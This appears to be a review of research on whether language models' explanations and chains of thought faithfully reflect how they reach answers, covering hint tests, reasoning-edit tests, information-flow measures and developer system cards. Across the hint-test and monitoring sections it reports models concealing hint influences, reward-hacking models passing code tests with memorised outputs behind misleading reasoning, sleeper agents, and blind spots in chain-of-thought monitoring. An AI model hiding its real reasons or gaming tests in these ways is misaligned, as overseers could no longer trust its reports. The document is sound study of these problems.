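| Model explained | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B (lowest) | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% |
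| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 35.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B (highest) | 70.4% | 81.2% | 36.5% |

Larger models in the Qwen 3 family had higher gains, but there was no clear trend among the proprietary models, and giving models more time to reason made little difference. Some of the remaining error would occur however good the explanations were, because a model can give different answers to the same question. Mayne and colleagues estimated that a predictor that always knew the model's most common answer would reach a gain of 77.8% for Qwen 3 32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B. The measured gains were around 35% for both, so this randomness accounts for less than half of the shortfall.

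The gain varied widely between datasets. It was 42.8% on diabetes and only 6.0% on the moral dilemmas, where it was negative for several small models. For Gemma 3 12B it was −30.4% on the moral dilemmas, so readers would have predicted that model better from its answer alone than with its explanation added.

The gain also depends on the predictor. Calculated from the accuracies that Mayne and colleagues report, it is about a third for the three weaker predictors and just under a quarter for GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, which started out more accurate. The predictors mostly agreed on which models had the better explanations, so a ranking is safer than any single percentage. But the ranking also depends on what information the predictor has at the start. Qwen 3 0.6B had the lowest gain in its family when the baseline predictors were given its original answer, and the highest when they were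 given only the new question. It almost always chose the same class, so its original answer alone was very informative.

### Explanations borrowed from other models

A positive gain could arise because any sensible explanation of the original answer helps, whether or not it describes the model's own criteria. Mayne and colleagues tested this by replacing each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer.

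| Family explained | Gain with the model's own explanation | Gain with another model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

In one pair of questions, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that a saleswoman would soon leave her job. GPT-5.2's explanation emphasised that she had been there for less than three years, while Claude's emphasised that her pay was low for her age and education. When her record was altered to give her a postgraduate education and three to five years at the company, GPT-5.2 predicted that she would stay, but Claude still predicted that she would leave. All five predictors got both models' new answers right when they had each model's own explanation, and both wrong when the explanations were swapped.

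Models' own explanations did better in every model family, and the differences were statistically significant. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have some privileged knowledge of how they decide, which an outside model can't get from their inputs and outputs. Some of this knowledge could come from the reasoning a model writes before answering, though the Gemma 3 models write none and still had a 1.7-point advantage.

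The privileged part is also small in this comparison, since explanations from other models delivered roughly nine-tenths of the gain. Some of this may be legitimate, because language models trained on similar data may well use similar criteria, which would make one model's explanation largely true of another. But some of it may come from correcting the predictors' tendency to expect too many changes. When the model's answer stayed the same between the two questions, predictors wrongly expected it to change in 17% to 39% of cases without an explanation, and in 12% to 20% with one. Mayne and colleagues conclude from this that accuracy with explanations is the better guide to faithfulness. However, a confident argument for the original answer might stop a predictor from expecting a change even if the model had decided on other grounds. The advantage over borrowed explanations is therefore better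 evidence of faithfulness than the full gain.

### Explanations that mislead every predictor

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors are wrong after reading it. The reported rates range from 5.8% of cases for Gemini 3 Flash to 15.1% for Qwen 3 0.6B. This definition includes cases where the predictors would also have been wrong without the explanation, so the rates probably overstate how often explanations cause the error.

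Some cases are hard to excuse, though. GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue and kill four men and making it swerve and kill four women. It let the car continue, explaining that with equal numbers it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, it chose to swerve into the men, so its answers did not come from the stated principle.

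Mayne and colleagues also found that, in the income data, misleading explanations were more common when education or occupation changed, while changes in race, sex and age made almost no difference. They infer that these models mostly have trouble describing how they use complicated features, rather than concealing social bias. In one of the exceptions, Claude Sonnet 4.5's explanation didn't mention race or marital status, but its prediction changed when those features did.

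### From prediction to process

A large gain shows that an explanation carries information about the model's behaviour, but not necessarily about how the model decides. If a model explained a heart disease diagnosis by correctly listing the answers it would give for a hundred similar patients, the gain would be 100%, but the list would contain no reason for the diagnosis. Ordinary explanations can also summarise behaviour accurately without giving the model's reasons, just as a surrogate can have high fidelity without giving a true account of the model's reasoning.

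The gap matters in practice when features are correlated. Suppose a model relies on a patient's menopausal status but its explanation mentions age instead. The two usually change together in real records, so the explanation would predict most answers correctly. An evaluator could separate the two features by changing one and leaving the other alone, but that can produce impossible patients. When Mayne and colleagues applied an earlier method that does this, it generated a woman in her thirties who had reached menopause at or after the age of 40. They use real records to avoid such cases, so their test can distinguish the two explanations only where the data contain similar patients who differ in one feature and not the other.

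Hase and Bansal made the opposite choice, acknowledging that no real reviewer would write some of their altered sentences but arguing that the model's treatment of strange inputs is also part of its behaviour. Mayne and colleagues found that the gain for Qwen 3 32B fell as the altered records differed more from the original, which fits their view that an explanation describes the criteria a model uses near one input. So a reported gain applies to a particular neighbourhood of inputs. Chen and colleagues likewise acknowledge that their results depend on the generated questions, and suggest that users and developers choose questions that matter for their application.

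Wrong predictions are also ambiguous, because the reader may need facts that the explanation leaves out. In an example that Mayne and colleagues take from Chen and colleagues, a model answers that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea, with the explanation that the hummingbird weighs two grams and the pea one. The reader must then predict the model's answer to whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, which requires knowing what weight the model uses for the bill. If the prediction is wrong, the model may still have compared the weights exactly as the explanation described.

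Chen and colleagues reply that readers should follow the explanation where it applies and use ordinary human knowledge for the rest, since testing the model's beliefs for every question would take too long. Under this rule, if a model explains that omnivores can use chopsticks but believes pigs aren't omnivores, it loses precision when it answers that pigs can't use them. The rule is reasonable if the aim is to help people predict the model, but it counts a consistent explanation as a failure. Mayne and colleagues instead limit the problem by using records that are similar to each other. Their predictors still need some idea of how the model regards things like a postgraduate degree, but they don't need new facts about dollar bills.

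Some true explanations also cannot produce a gain. When GPT-5.2 had to choose between two outcomes that each killed five people and spared five, it explained that it had picked one arbitrarily. If that was true, its choice followed no pattern that could be predicted. Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure can't check such a claim, and suggest asking the model the same question many times and comparing the distributions of its answers with the predictions. Chen and colleagues similarly distinguish faithfulness from simulatability, which they call a special case of it. Like Lyu and colleagues, they give a model's raw weights as an example of a faithful explanation that is of little use to people.

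Only a chain of thought can have influenced the answer, so we might expect it to help prediction more than an explanation written afterwards, if prediction tracks the process behind the answer. Chen and colleagues expected this but found no clear difference. Hong and Roth found a slight advantage for explanations written afterwards. For the Qwen 3 models, Mayne and colleagues found that explanations addressed to users improved prediction more than reasoning traces did, perhaps because the traces were about five times as long and the relevant points were harder to find. A measure that favours short, well-organised text is useful for choosing what to show people, but that preference has little to do with which text the model used.

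Researchers disagree about what to call this property. Hong and Roth use the same comparison but say they don't claim the explanations are faithful, because an explanation can improve predictions while being persuasive rather than diagnostic. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) calls an explanation that helps in this test "useful for simulation". *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024) treats faithfulness as a separate property. It reports that, in its simulations, robust explanations were best for counterfactual prediction, while faithful ones were best for a task about forbidden features.

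Mayne and colleagues defend the stronger word by pointing to the advantage of a model's own explanations, and by arguing that rival tests depend on weaknesses that newer models increasingly lack. They accept that their measure describes the average case and may not be enough where safety depends on the worst case. This limitation is serious because an average can hide rare failures. If a hidden influence changes the model's answer on one altered question in a hundred, an explanation that never mentions it lowers a predictor's accuracy by at most one percentage point. They also leave open whether results from harmless questions carry over to settings where a model has an incentive to misreport its reasons.

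## Faithfulness of written reasoning as disclosure and as reliance

Researchers who study chains of thought often look for hidden influences by planting one in the prompt and checking whether the written reasoning mentions it. This measures disclosure, which means that the text mentions what influenced the answer. Other researchers alter the reasoning and check whether the answer changes, which measures reliance, meaning that the answer depends on the text. Both groups report their results as faithfulness, although they measure different properties.

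Suppose five friends ask a model to split a restaurant bill. The dishes add up to £80, so each friend owes £16. The prompt also contains a note that wrongly lists the waiter's total as £90, and because of this note the model answers £18. To test reliance, an evaluator changes the £90 in the model's reasoning to £100, deletes everything after it and asks for the answer again.

| Disclosure | Reliance | What the model writes before answering £18 | Answer after the edit |
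|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | "The waiter's total is £90, and a fifth of that is £18." | £20 |
| Yes | No | "The waiter's total is £90, and a fifth of that is £18." | £18 |
| No | Yes | "The dishes add up to £90, and a fifth of that is £18." | £20 |
| No | No | "The dishes add up to £90, and a fifth of that is £18." | £18 |

Evaluators can't detect reliance by reading the reasoning, because the same sentence can occur with or without it. They can't detect disclosure from the edit either, because the answer can move to £20 whether or not the model mentioned the waiter. To know that the sentence about the dishes leaves something out, they must already know that the note changed the answer.

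### The hint test

In a hint test, evaluators know what the reasoning should mention because they planted it. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, sets out the usual procedure. The evaluator asks a multiple-choice question and records the baseline answer $a_{\text{base}}$. The evaluator then asks the same question with a hint that points to one of the wrong options, $a_{\text{target}}$, and records the new answer $a_{\text{hint}}$. The hint counts as an influence only if

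$$a_{\text{hint}} \neq a_{\text{base}} \quad\text{and}\quad a_{\text{hint}} = a_{\text{target}}.$$

In those cases, the evaluator searches the reasoning for an acknowledgement of the hint. The reported rate is

$$\text{disclosure rate} = \frac{\text{influenced cases in which the reasoning acknowledges the hint}}{\text{all influenced cases}}.$$

If a hint changes 100 of 500 answers and the reasoning acknowledges the hint in 40 of those 100, the rate is 40%, because the other 400 questions are excluded. The test also assumes that the hint caused the change, but a model that was about equally likely to give either of two answers might have switched after any change to the prompt. Young reduced this problem by running the models at the setting that makes their output least random, but a comparison with an irrelevant added sentence would show how large the problem is.

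Turpin and colleagues introduced the approach in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They biased the prompts for difficult reasoning tasks, for instance by arranging the worked examples so their answers formed a pattern, or by attributing an answer to an authority. The models' answers followed the bias, but their chains of thought gave other reasons.

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) applied the test to reasoning models. Developers train these models, usually by reinforcement learning (which rewards successful outputs), to write long chains of thought before they answer. Young reports that when a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average, so the omissions weren't simply due to brevity. In Chen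 and colleagues' tests of models that had learned in training to exploit hints for reward, the models mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time.

### Inserted words

Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023), in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, looked for undisclosed influences by inserting words instead of suggesting answers. In one task, the model decides whether a hypothesis follows from a premise, contradicts it or does neither. One premise describes a man in a black suit playing an instrument with his symphony, and the hypothesis is "A tall person in a suit." The model answered "neutral" and explained that not all men are tall. When the researchers inserted "blue" before "suit", the model switched to "contradiction" and explained that a man is not a tall person. The explanation fails the test because it doesn't mention "blue".

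Atanasova and colleagues trained small models to write explanations. For each input, they tried inserting random adjectives and adverbs, as well as words chosen by a second network, in several positions. On one dataset of common-sense questions, these insertions changed one model's answer on 67% of the questions, and for 88% of those they found an explanation that didn't mention the inserted word. They report the product, 59% of all questions. In a hint test, researchers would count only the questions where the answer changed and so report the 88%, which makes the two kinds of result hard to compare.

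They warn against reading any of these percentages as an overall rate of unfaithfulness. The test covers only explanations of changed predictions, and a longer search could find more failures. The inserted word might also change the answer indirectly, by drawing the model's attention to another part of the text. They argue that the explanation should still mention the word, because the model changed its answer when the word appeared.

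Researchers still use this test to compare ways of producing explanations. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) does so with a language model choosing which adjectives and adverbs to insert. Mayne and colleagues object that random insertions often produce irrelevant or unnatural inputs. This objection applies less to the hint test, because users do tell models what they think the answer is.

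Atanasova and colleagues also tested whether the stated reasons by themselves lead to the same answer. In one case, a model explained a "neutral" verdict by writing that people who are talking aren't necessarily having a chat. Given only "People are talking" and "They are having a chat", it decided that the second followed from the first. The problem is in what the explanation states, so someone searching for missing influences could easily overlook it.

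### Disclosure in newer models

Young repeated the hint test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, several of which were among their developers' leading models in early 2026. The test used 498 exam questions, some in graduate-level science, and six kinds of hint. The models disclosed the hint in 69.7% of the 10,276 cases where it influenced their answer, and individual models ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Another language model judged whether the hint was disclosed, and a different way of judging gave higher rates for most of the models.

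The rate depended heavily on the kind of hint. The table leaves out the sixth kind, which put the target answer in the first position and rarely had any effect.

| Hint in the prompt | Influenced cases | Disclosure rate |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Tags that look like question data contain the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
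| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer through unauthorised access | 3,232 | 79.4% |

Models were least likely to acknowledge social pressure and most likely to acknowledge hints that involve breaking rules, although Young had expected the lowest rates for less conspicuous hints, such as the tags. Young also describes an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1, given hints on logic puzzles, acknowledged 94.6% of the harmful hints but fewer than 2% of the helpful ones. A disclosure rate therefore depends on the hints used, and a high rate for hints involving stolen answers is weak evidence of a high rate for hints involving flattery.

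The newer model did better than its predecessor in both the DeepSeek and Qwen families, but these results don't show how much disclosure has improved since 2025. When Young retested DeepSeek-R1, its disclosure rate was 74.8%, almost twice the 39% reported by Chen and colleagues (2025). Young suggests that the hints were more explicit, that the judge accepted a wider range of acknowledgements, and that the provider may have updated the model. Because the same model's rate can differ this much between studies, a similar rise between models tested in different studies can't be attributed to the models.

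A disclosure rate also doesn't measure how often a model follows hints. Hints changed Qwen3.5-27B's answer to the target in 44.6% of hinted runs and Seed-1.6-Flash's in 22.4%. Qwen disclosed the influence much more often, in 68.3% of those cases against Seed's 39.7%. But both models followed a hint without disclosing it in about 14% of hinted runs, which is each model's influence rate multiplied by its share of undisclosed cases. Someone who wants to know how often a hidden influence will affect an answer needs this combined rate.

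The result also depends on which text the evaluator searches. Young counted keywords related to the hints separately in the reasoning and in the final reply to the user. Averaged over the models, they appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the replies. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young infers that models systematically suppress acknowledgement of the hint in their replies. That may be too strong, because the prompt told the models to select exactly one answer, and a reply that does only that has little room to mention a hint. Still, people who see only a reply that leaves out the hint won't learn about it.

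### Four interventions on the text

The standard tests of reliance come from *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023). Almost all of the researchers were from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. They tested a 175-billion-parameter assistant model on eight multiple-choice tasks and made four kinds of changes to its chains of thought. Each tests for a different way the written reasoning might fail to be the real basis for the answer.

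| Intervention | What the evaluator does | Result that would count against the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Early answering | Cuts the reasoning off after a sentence and asks for the answer | The answer is the same as with the full text |
| Added mistake | Puts an error into one sentence and lets the model continue from there | The answer is the same as before |
| Paraphrase | Has a language model reword the beginning, then lets the tested model continue | The answers become less accurate |
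| Filler tokens | Replaces the whole text with a series of dots | The answers are more accurate than with no text at all |

In one question, 30% of a population own at least one television, and 24% of those own at least four. The model correctly multiplied the two numbers to get 7.2%. When the evaluator changed the 24% in the reasoning to 20%, the model worked out 6%, which wasn't among the options. It then switched its answer from 7.2% to 4.67%, so its answer clearly depended on the written numbers.

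The paraphrase test checks for information hidden in the wording of the reasoning. A model might use particular phrases as a code that improves its answers but that human readers can't understand. Rewording the reasoning would destroy the code while keeping the meaning. Accuracy stayed about the same after rewording on almost every task, which is evidence against such a code. The filler-token test replaces the reasoning with dots to check whether reasoning helps only because extra text gives the model more computation before it answers. The dots didn't improve accuracy, so extra computation alone doesn't explain the benefit of the reasoning.

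Results for early answering and added mistakes varied widely between tasks. Lanham and colleagues summarise them with a number, roughly the average share of answers that change across all the places where the intervention can happen. Higher values mean more reliance.

| Task | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Early answering | Added mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra word problems (AQuA) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
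| Logic questions (LogiQA) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 68% | 71% | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Text completion (HellaSwag) | 71% | 66% | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Easy school science (ARC Easy) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

A model can rely on its written reasoning without becoming much more accurate. On the logic questions, reasoning improved accuracy by only about one percentage point, but the model's answers depended on the reasoning more than they did in any other task except algebra. On text completion, the model also relied on its reasoning to some extent, even though reasoning lowered its accuracy.

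### Easy questions and unchanged answers

Lanham and colleagues treat an unchanged answer as a sign that the reasoning is post-hoc, meaning that the model wrote it after the conclusion was already settled. But a model may give the same answer simply because the question is easy. On ARC Easy, the model was right 96% of the time with its reasoning and 96% of the time without it. Each question has one right option, so the two answers must agree whenever both are right. With accuracies $a$ and $b$,

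$$\text{share of answers that can differ} \le (1-a) + (1-b) = 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08.$$

Removing the reasoning could have changed at most about 8% of the answers, however much the model used the text when it was there. The same formula sets no limit for the algebra problems.

Difficulty doesn't fully explain why the reasoning changed so few answers. On OpenBookQA, another set of school science questions, accuracy was 82% without reasoning and 84% with it, so up to 34% of answers could have differed, but the reasoning changed fewer than 10%. This result shows only that the model did not need the written steps. It may have been able to reach the answer from either its own knowledge or the steps, just as the film classifier could use either "superb" or "wonderful". Deleting the steps would then have no effect even if the model normally used them.

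The same problem affects comparisons between models. On seven of the eight tasks, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer after reasoning more often than the 175-billion model did. On sums with 2 to 16 numbers, reliance was lower for larger models and for easier sums. Lanham and colleagues conclude that larger models produce less faithful reasoning on most of the tasks, and suggest that this is because larger models can often predict the answer without reasoning. If so, the results are evidence of greater ability, and don't show that a larger model's reasoning would be a worse guide on problems as hard for it as these are for the smaller model.

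An added mistake can also leave the answer unchanged even when the model uses the text, because the model continues the reasoning after the altered sentence and can correct the error. Some of the supposed mistakes may not be mistakes, since Lanham and colleagues judged that at least 80% were plausible ones. A changed answer is better evidence of reliance, but it shows only that the model responds to altered text. Lanham and colleagues present each test as ruling out one kind of failure rather than as proof of faithfulness.

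### Reliance without disclosure

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, tested the same chains of thought for both disclosure and reliance. They gave hints to three open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. When a hint changed the answer, the reasoning failed to mention it at least 80% of the time for every model, dataset and kind of hint. They then took the chains of thought that didn't mention the hint, replaced each with three dots, and checked whether the answer changed. Lanham and colleagues had instead used filler tokens to see whether accuracy improved. In Zaman and Srivastava's test, the answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% for one model with one kind of hint.

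In those cases the answer relied on reasoning that did not disclose the hint, as in the third row of the restaurant example. The hint may have influenced the answer by influencing the reasoning. Researchers disagree about whether the omission still makes such reasoning unfaithful.

Zaman and Srivastava also used a method that trains a model to unlearn one reasoning step at a time and counts the step as faithful if the model's answer then changes. For one model, at least half of the testable texts that made no disclosure contained a faithful step. But the model answers without written reasoning in this test, so the result shows only that the answer depends on knowledge expressed in the step. It doesn't establish whether the answer depends on the text itself.

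### Measures of information flow

Hint tests need a hint, and text edits need an evaluator to decide what to change. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, wanted measures that work for any task. They call a chain of thought faithful if the information that determines the answer passes from the prompt $P$ through the reasoning $C$ to the answer $A$, with no shortcut directly from $P$ to $A$. This requires three properties:

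$$\text{sufficiency: } H(A \mid C) \text{ is low}, \qquad \text{completeness: } I(P; A \mid C) \approx 0, \qquad \text{necessity: } A \text{ depends causally on } C.$$

$H(A \mid C)$ is how uncertain a reader still is about the answer after reading the reasoning. $I(P;A\mid C)$ is how much that uncertainty would fall if the reader also saw the prompt. "Necessity" is another term for reliance.

Completeness resembles disclosure but is weaker, because it requires an influence to pass through the text but does not require the text to identify it. In the restaurant example, someone who reads "The dishes add up to £90, and a fifth of that is £18" can already predict the answer of £18, so the prompt adds nothing. The reasoning is therefore complete, but it does not reveal that the £90 came from the waiter.

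To measure necessity, Jia and colleagues stop the model from attending to its reasoning while it answers, and record how far the probabilities of the answers move:

$$\text{KL-Nec} = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(A \mid P, C)\,\|\,p(A \mid P)\big).$$

Suppose a model with two options gives the hinted one a probability of 0.98. If this probability falls to 0.5 when the reasoning is blocked, KL-Nec is about 0.60. If it falls only to 0.95, KL-Nec is about 0.01. A higher score is supposed to mean more faithful reasoning. A companion measure, computed by blocking the prompt instead, should be low when the reasoning is faithful.

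They also have measures based on gradients. They add up the sizes of the gradients over the tokens of each part, which gives totals $G_P$ for the prompt, $G_C$ for the reasoning and $G_A$ for the answer. The gradient version of necessity is

$$\text{Grad-Nec} = \frac{G_C}{G_P + G_C + G_A}.$$

This is the reasoning's share of the answer's sensitivity. Because $G_C$ is a sum over tokens, longer reasoning tends to get a larger share even if each token matters no more than in shorter reasoning.

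Jia and colleagues tested the measures on two models, using science questions where a hint had changed the answer. Four language models judged whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence, and found that it did 89.4% of the time for Qwen3-8B and 54.3% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B. The gradient measures and the entropy measure of sufficiency also scored Qwen higher. KL-Nec ranked DeepSeek higher, contrary to the disclosure rates, because blocking the reasoning changed Qwen's answers less than DeepSeek's. Jia and colleagues conclude that KL-Nec is biased and unreliable as a measure of faithfulness when used alone.

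That conclusion assumes that the model that discloses more in its written reasoning should also rely more on that reasoning. But a model can write that it is following the professor's suggestion and still take the answer straight from the prompt. When the evaluator blocks its reasoning, the hint is still in the prompt, so its answer barely changes and KL-Nec is low. The inverted order may therefore be a correct measurement of reliance rather than disclosure. The other measures' agreement with the expected order is also weak evidence for them, since a measure unrelated to disclosure would put two models in that order half the time. The differences were statistically significant across questions, but that shows only that the two models differ on each measure.

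Scores based on changes in probability also need careful interpretation because they can depend on how certain the model is of its answer. Jia and colleagues found that the companion measure depended strongly on this certainty in a model trained to repair code. They designed the repair task to study models that pass visible tests by returning memorised outputs while their reasoning describes an ordinary search for the bug. They report that discouraging the direct path from prompt to answer during training made such shortcuts more visible in the reasoning.

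### What developers report

Anthropic's 2025 *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, a report on the model's abilities and risks, states, "Unfortunately, we do not currently have viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness." The best earlier evaluations, including those by Chen and colleagues (2025), depended on subtle misbehaviour that Anthropic no longer regularly saw in its recent models. If a hint almost never changes a model's answer, evaluators have hardly any cases in which to check whether the model acknowledges using it. Mayne and colleagues quote the system card's sentence and call this the "vanishing signal problem". This problem had not arisen in the open-weight models that Young tested, which still followed 20% to 45% of hints, although his hints were fairly blunt.

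Anthropic nevertheless expected Sonnet 4.5's reasoning to be "reasonably faithful", to a degree that makes it useful for safety. As evidence, it reported that the reasoning was legible and relevant, and that a review of transcripts from late in training had found no cases where it was clearly misleading about what the model did next. The review compared the text with the model's later actions, which is different from measuring disclosure or reliance. It can expose a model that writes one plan and carries out another. But in the restaurant example, the sentence about the dishes fits the answer of £18, so a reviewer who didn't check the sum would find nothing wrong.

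Other cards make more limited claims. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card* tells users that the visible reasoning has "an uncertain degree of accuracy". In December 2025, Anthropic added a paragraph to the card for Claude Opus 4.5 clarifying that it still refrained from training on the model's chain of thought (Anthropic, 2025). Lanham and colleagues had suggested that training on human preferences might teach a model to disguise reasoning that people would disapprove of. Leaving the chain of thought out of training removes one possible reason for a model to do this, but it doesn't measure how faithful the reasoning is.

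*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* discusses chain-of-thought monitoring of that 2026 model, in which evaluators read the model's reasoning for signs of misconduct. How well this works is now often studied as a separate property, called monitorability. The critique's main objection is that monitoring misses any reasoning the model never writes down, though it adds that this doesn't show the model to be unsafe. An evaluator running a hint test knows which influence to look for, but someone monitoring ordinary transcripts usually doesn't, so they can't tell whether reasoning that looks harmless has left anything out.

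## Whether tests of outputs can establish faithfulness

Hint tests and corruption tests compare what a model writes in different situations. Parcalabescu and Frank argue that such comparisons cannot measure the faithfulness of any self-explanation, including a chain of thought.

1. An explanation is faithful only if it accurately describes the process inside the model that produced the answer.
2. Existing tests change the input or the written reasoning and check whether the model's outputs still fit together. They don't examine how the explanation relates to the internal process.
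3. Outputs can fit together even if one process produces the answer and a different one produces the explanation.
4. Consistent outputs are therefore necessary for faithfulness, but not sufficient.
5. So the tests measure self-consistency, and nobody yet knows how to measure faithfulness.

To support the third step, Parcalabescu and Frank point to "sleeper agents", models with hidden behaviour that appears only under certain conditions. Such a model's explanations could be consistent in every test that lacks the trigger. A favourable result is therefore provisional, because the evaluator may not have found the edit that exposes an inconsistency. They compare the tests to a police officer questioning a suspect for hours, and want something closer to a lie detector, which picks up signs the suspect can't easily suppress. But they admit that looking inside the model would not by itself settle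 whether an explanation is faithful, since it is unclear how far the parameters behind the answer and the explanation may differ before the explanation stops being faithful.

The argument shows that passing a test doesn't prove faithfulness, but a pass can still be evidence of it. With $F$ for "the explanation is faithful",

$$\frac{P(F \mid \text{pass})}{P(\text{not } F \mid \text{pass})} = \frac{P(\text{pass} \mid F)}{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{not } F)} \times \frac{P(F)}{P(\text{not } F)}.$$

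If 90% of faithful explanations and 60% of unfaithful ones pass a test, a pass raises the probability of faithfulness only from 50% to 60%. If 5% of unfaithful ones pass instead, a pass raises the probability to about 95%. To find the real rates, researchers need explanations they already know to be unfaithful.

### Whether consistency is necessary

If the fourth step is right, a failed test at least proves that an explanation is unfaithful. Some of Parcalabescu and Frank's own remarks make this doubtful. They note that a model could use shared parameters and still give contradictory answers. They also say that nobody should expect a model to mention a planted hint it doesn't recognise, whether or not its explanation is faithful. And they object that the corruption tests are based on the assumption that the model's answer depends on its written reasoning, when the answer may be based on the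 question instead.

Faithful explanations don't always have to be consistent across inputs. Suppose a model refuses one applicant a loan because of missed payments, but approves another with missed payments because of their large savings. If the model explains the refusal by citing the missed payments, that explanation may be accurate. It would be false to claim that the model refuses everyone with missed payments. Whatever a faithful explanation implies has to be true of the model, but many tests demand more than that.

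### Comparing input contributions

Parcalabescu and Frank propose a measure of their own, CC-SHAP, which checks whether the same parts of the input contribute to the answer and to the explanation. It does this with Shapley values. Let $\phi_j^t$ be the value of input token $j$ for the probability of output token $t$. CC-SHAP scales the values so that their sizes add up to 1, then averages them over the $T$ tokens of the output:

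$$r_j^t = \frac{\phi_j^t}{\sum_i |\phi_i^t|}, \qquad c_j = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t r_j^t.$$

This gives one list of contributions for the answer and another for the explanation. The score is the cosine similarity of the two lists,

$$\text{CC-SHAP} = \cos\big(c^{\text{answer}}, c^{\text{explanation}}\big),$$

which runs from −1 to 1.

In one of Parcalabescu and Frank's test questions, the model must choose which sentence is against common sense, "Lobsters live in the ocean" or "Lobsters live in the mountains". If "lobsters", "ocean" and "mountains" contribute 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7 to the answer and 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5 to the explanation, the score is 0.92. If they instead contribute 0.7, 0.1 and −0.2 to the explanation, the score is 0.02. Calculating the contributions exactly would require every combination of masked tokens, about a trillion for a 40-token prompt. Parcalabescu and Frank sample 81 for a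 prompt of that length, and the measure still takes around four minutes per example.

They regard similar contributions as another necessary condition for faithfulness, but this too is doubtful. The word "mountains" might determine the answer, but a true explanation also has to say that lobsters live in the sea, and the model may rely heavily on "lobsters" and "ocean" to write that. A high score isn't sufficient either, because the formula ignores what the explanation says. A model could rely on "mountains" both for its answer and for a false account of its reasons.

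Parcalabescu and Frank classify CC-SHAP as a measure of self-consistency because it compares how the input contributes to two outputs and doesn't analyse weights or circuits. They think it comes closer to the model's inner workings than earlier tests do. But each Shapley value is calculated from output probabilities on masked inputs, so CC-SHAP still works by comparing outputs systematically. It describes the model's behaviour in more detail than those tests but doesn't show the process behind it.

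The extra detail can reveal changes that the usual insertion test would miss. In one example, Parcalabescu and Frank inserted "outside" into a question about reading. For four of the five models they examined, the contributions to the answer stayed similar, but those to the explanation changed markedly.

### Seven tests on the same models

Earlier studies had used different models and data, so their results were hard to compare. Parcalabescu and Frank ran seven existing tests and CC-SHAP on 11 open models and five tasks, with 100 examples per task. The models were base and chat versions of LLaMA 2, Mistral and Falcon, plus the much older GPT-2. Four of the models had the scores below on e-SNLI, a task in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another. The percentages are the share of explanations that passed.

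| Test | LLaMA 2 7B | LLaMA 2 7B chat | Falcon 7B | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted words | 65% | 52% | 12% | 58% |
| Hint test | 1% | 38% | 1% | 100% |
| Early answering | 53% | 27% | 1% | 0% |
| Filler tokens | 57% | 27% | 0% | 0% |
| Added mistakes | 58% | 18% | 5% | 0% |
| Paraphrase | 47% | 71% | 99% | 100% |
| CC-SHAP, explanation after the answer | −0.11 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| CC-SHAP, chain of thought | −0.02 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.00 |

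GPT-2's results show that some of these percentages measure little about explanations. The model gives the same answer despite the edits, which counts as a pass in the hint and paraphrase tests and as a failure in the early answering, filler token and added mistake tests. Its insensitivity to the edits therefore gives it perfect scores on two tests and zero on three.

CC-SHAP scores were higher for the chat versions of LLaMA 2 and Mistral than for the base versions on most tasks, but Falcon showed no clear pattern. Among models with 7 to 40 billion parameters, self-consistency had no clear relation to size. Of the existing tests, the insertion test agreed with CC-SHAP most often, but the correlation between the two was 0.1 or higher in only 23 of the 55 combinations of model and task. With 100 examples, correlations of that size often arise by chance.

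Parcalabescu and Frank present the disagreement as evidence that the tests don't measure faithfulness. If faithfulness is a single quantity, tests that give the same model 1% and 65% can't all measure it accurately. But one of them still could, and we can't tell which from the scores. The case for calling all of them self-consistency tests therefore depends on the argument about internal processes.

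### What users can check

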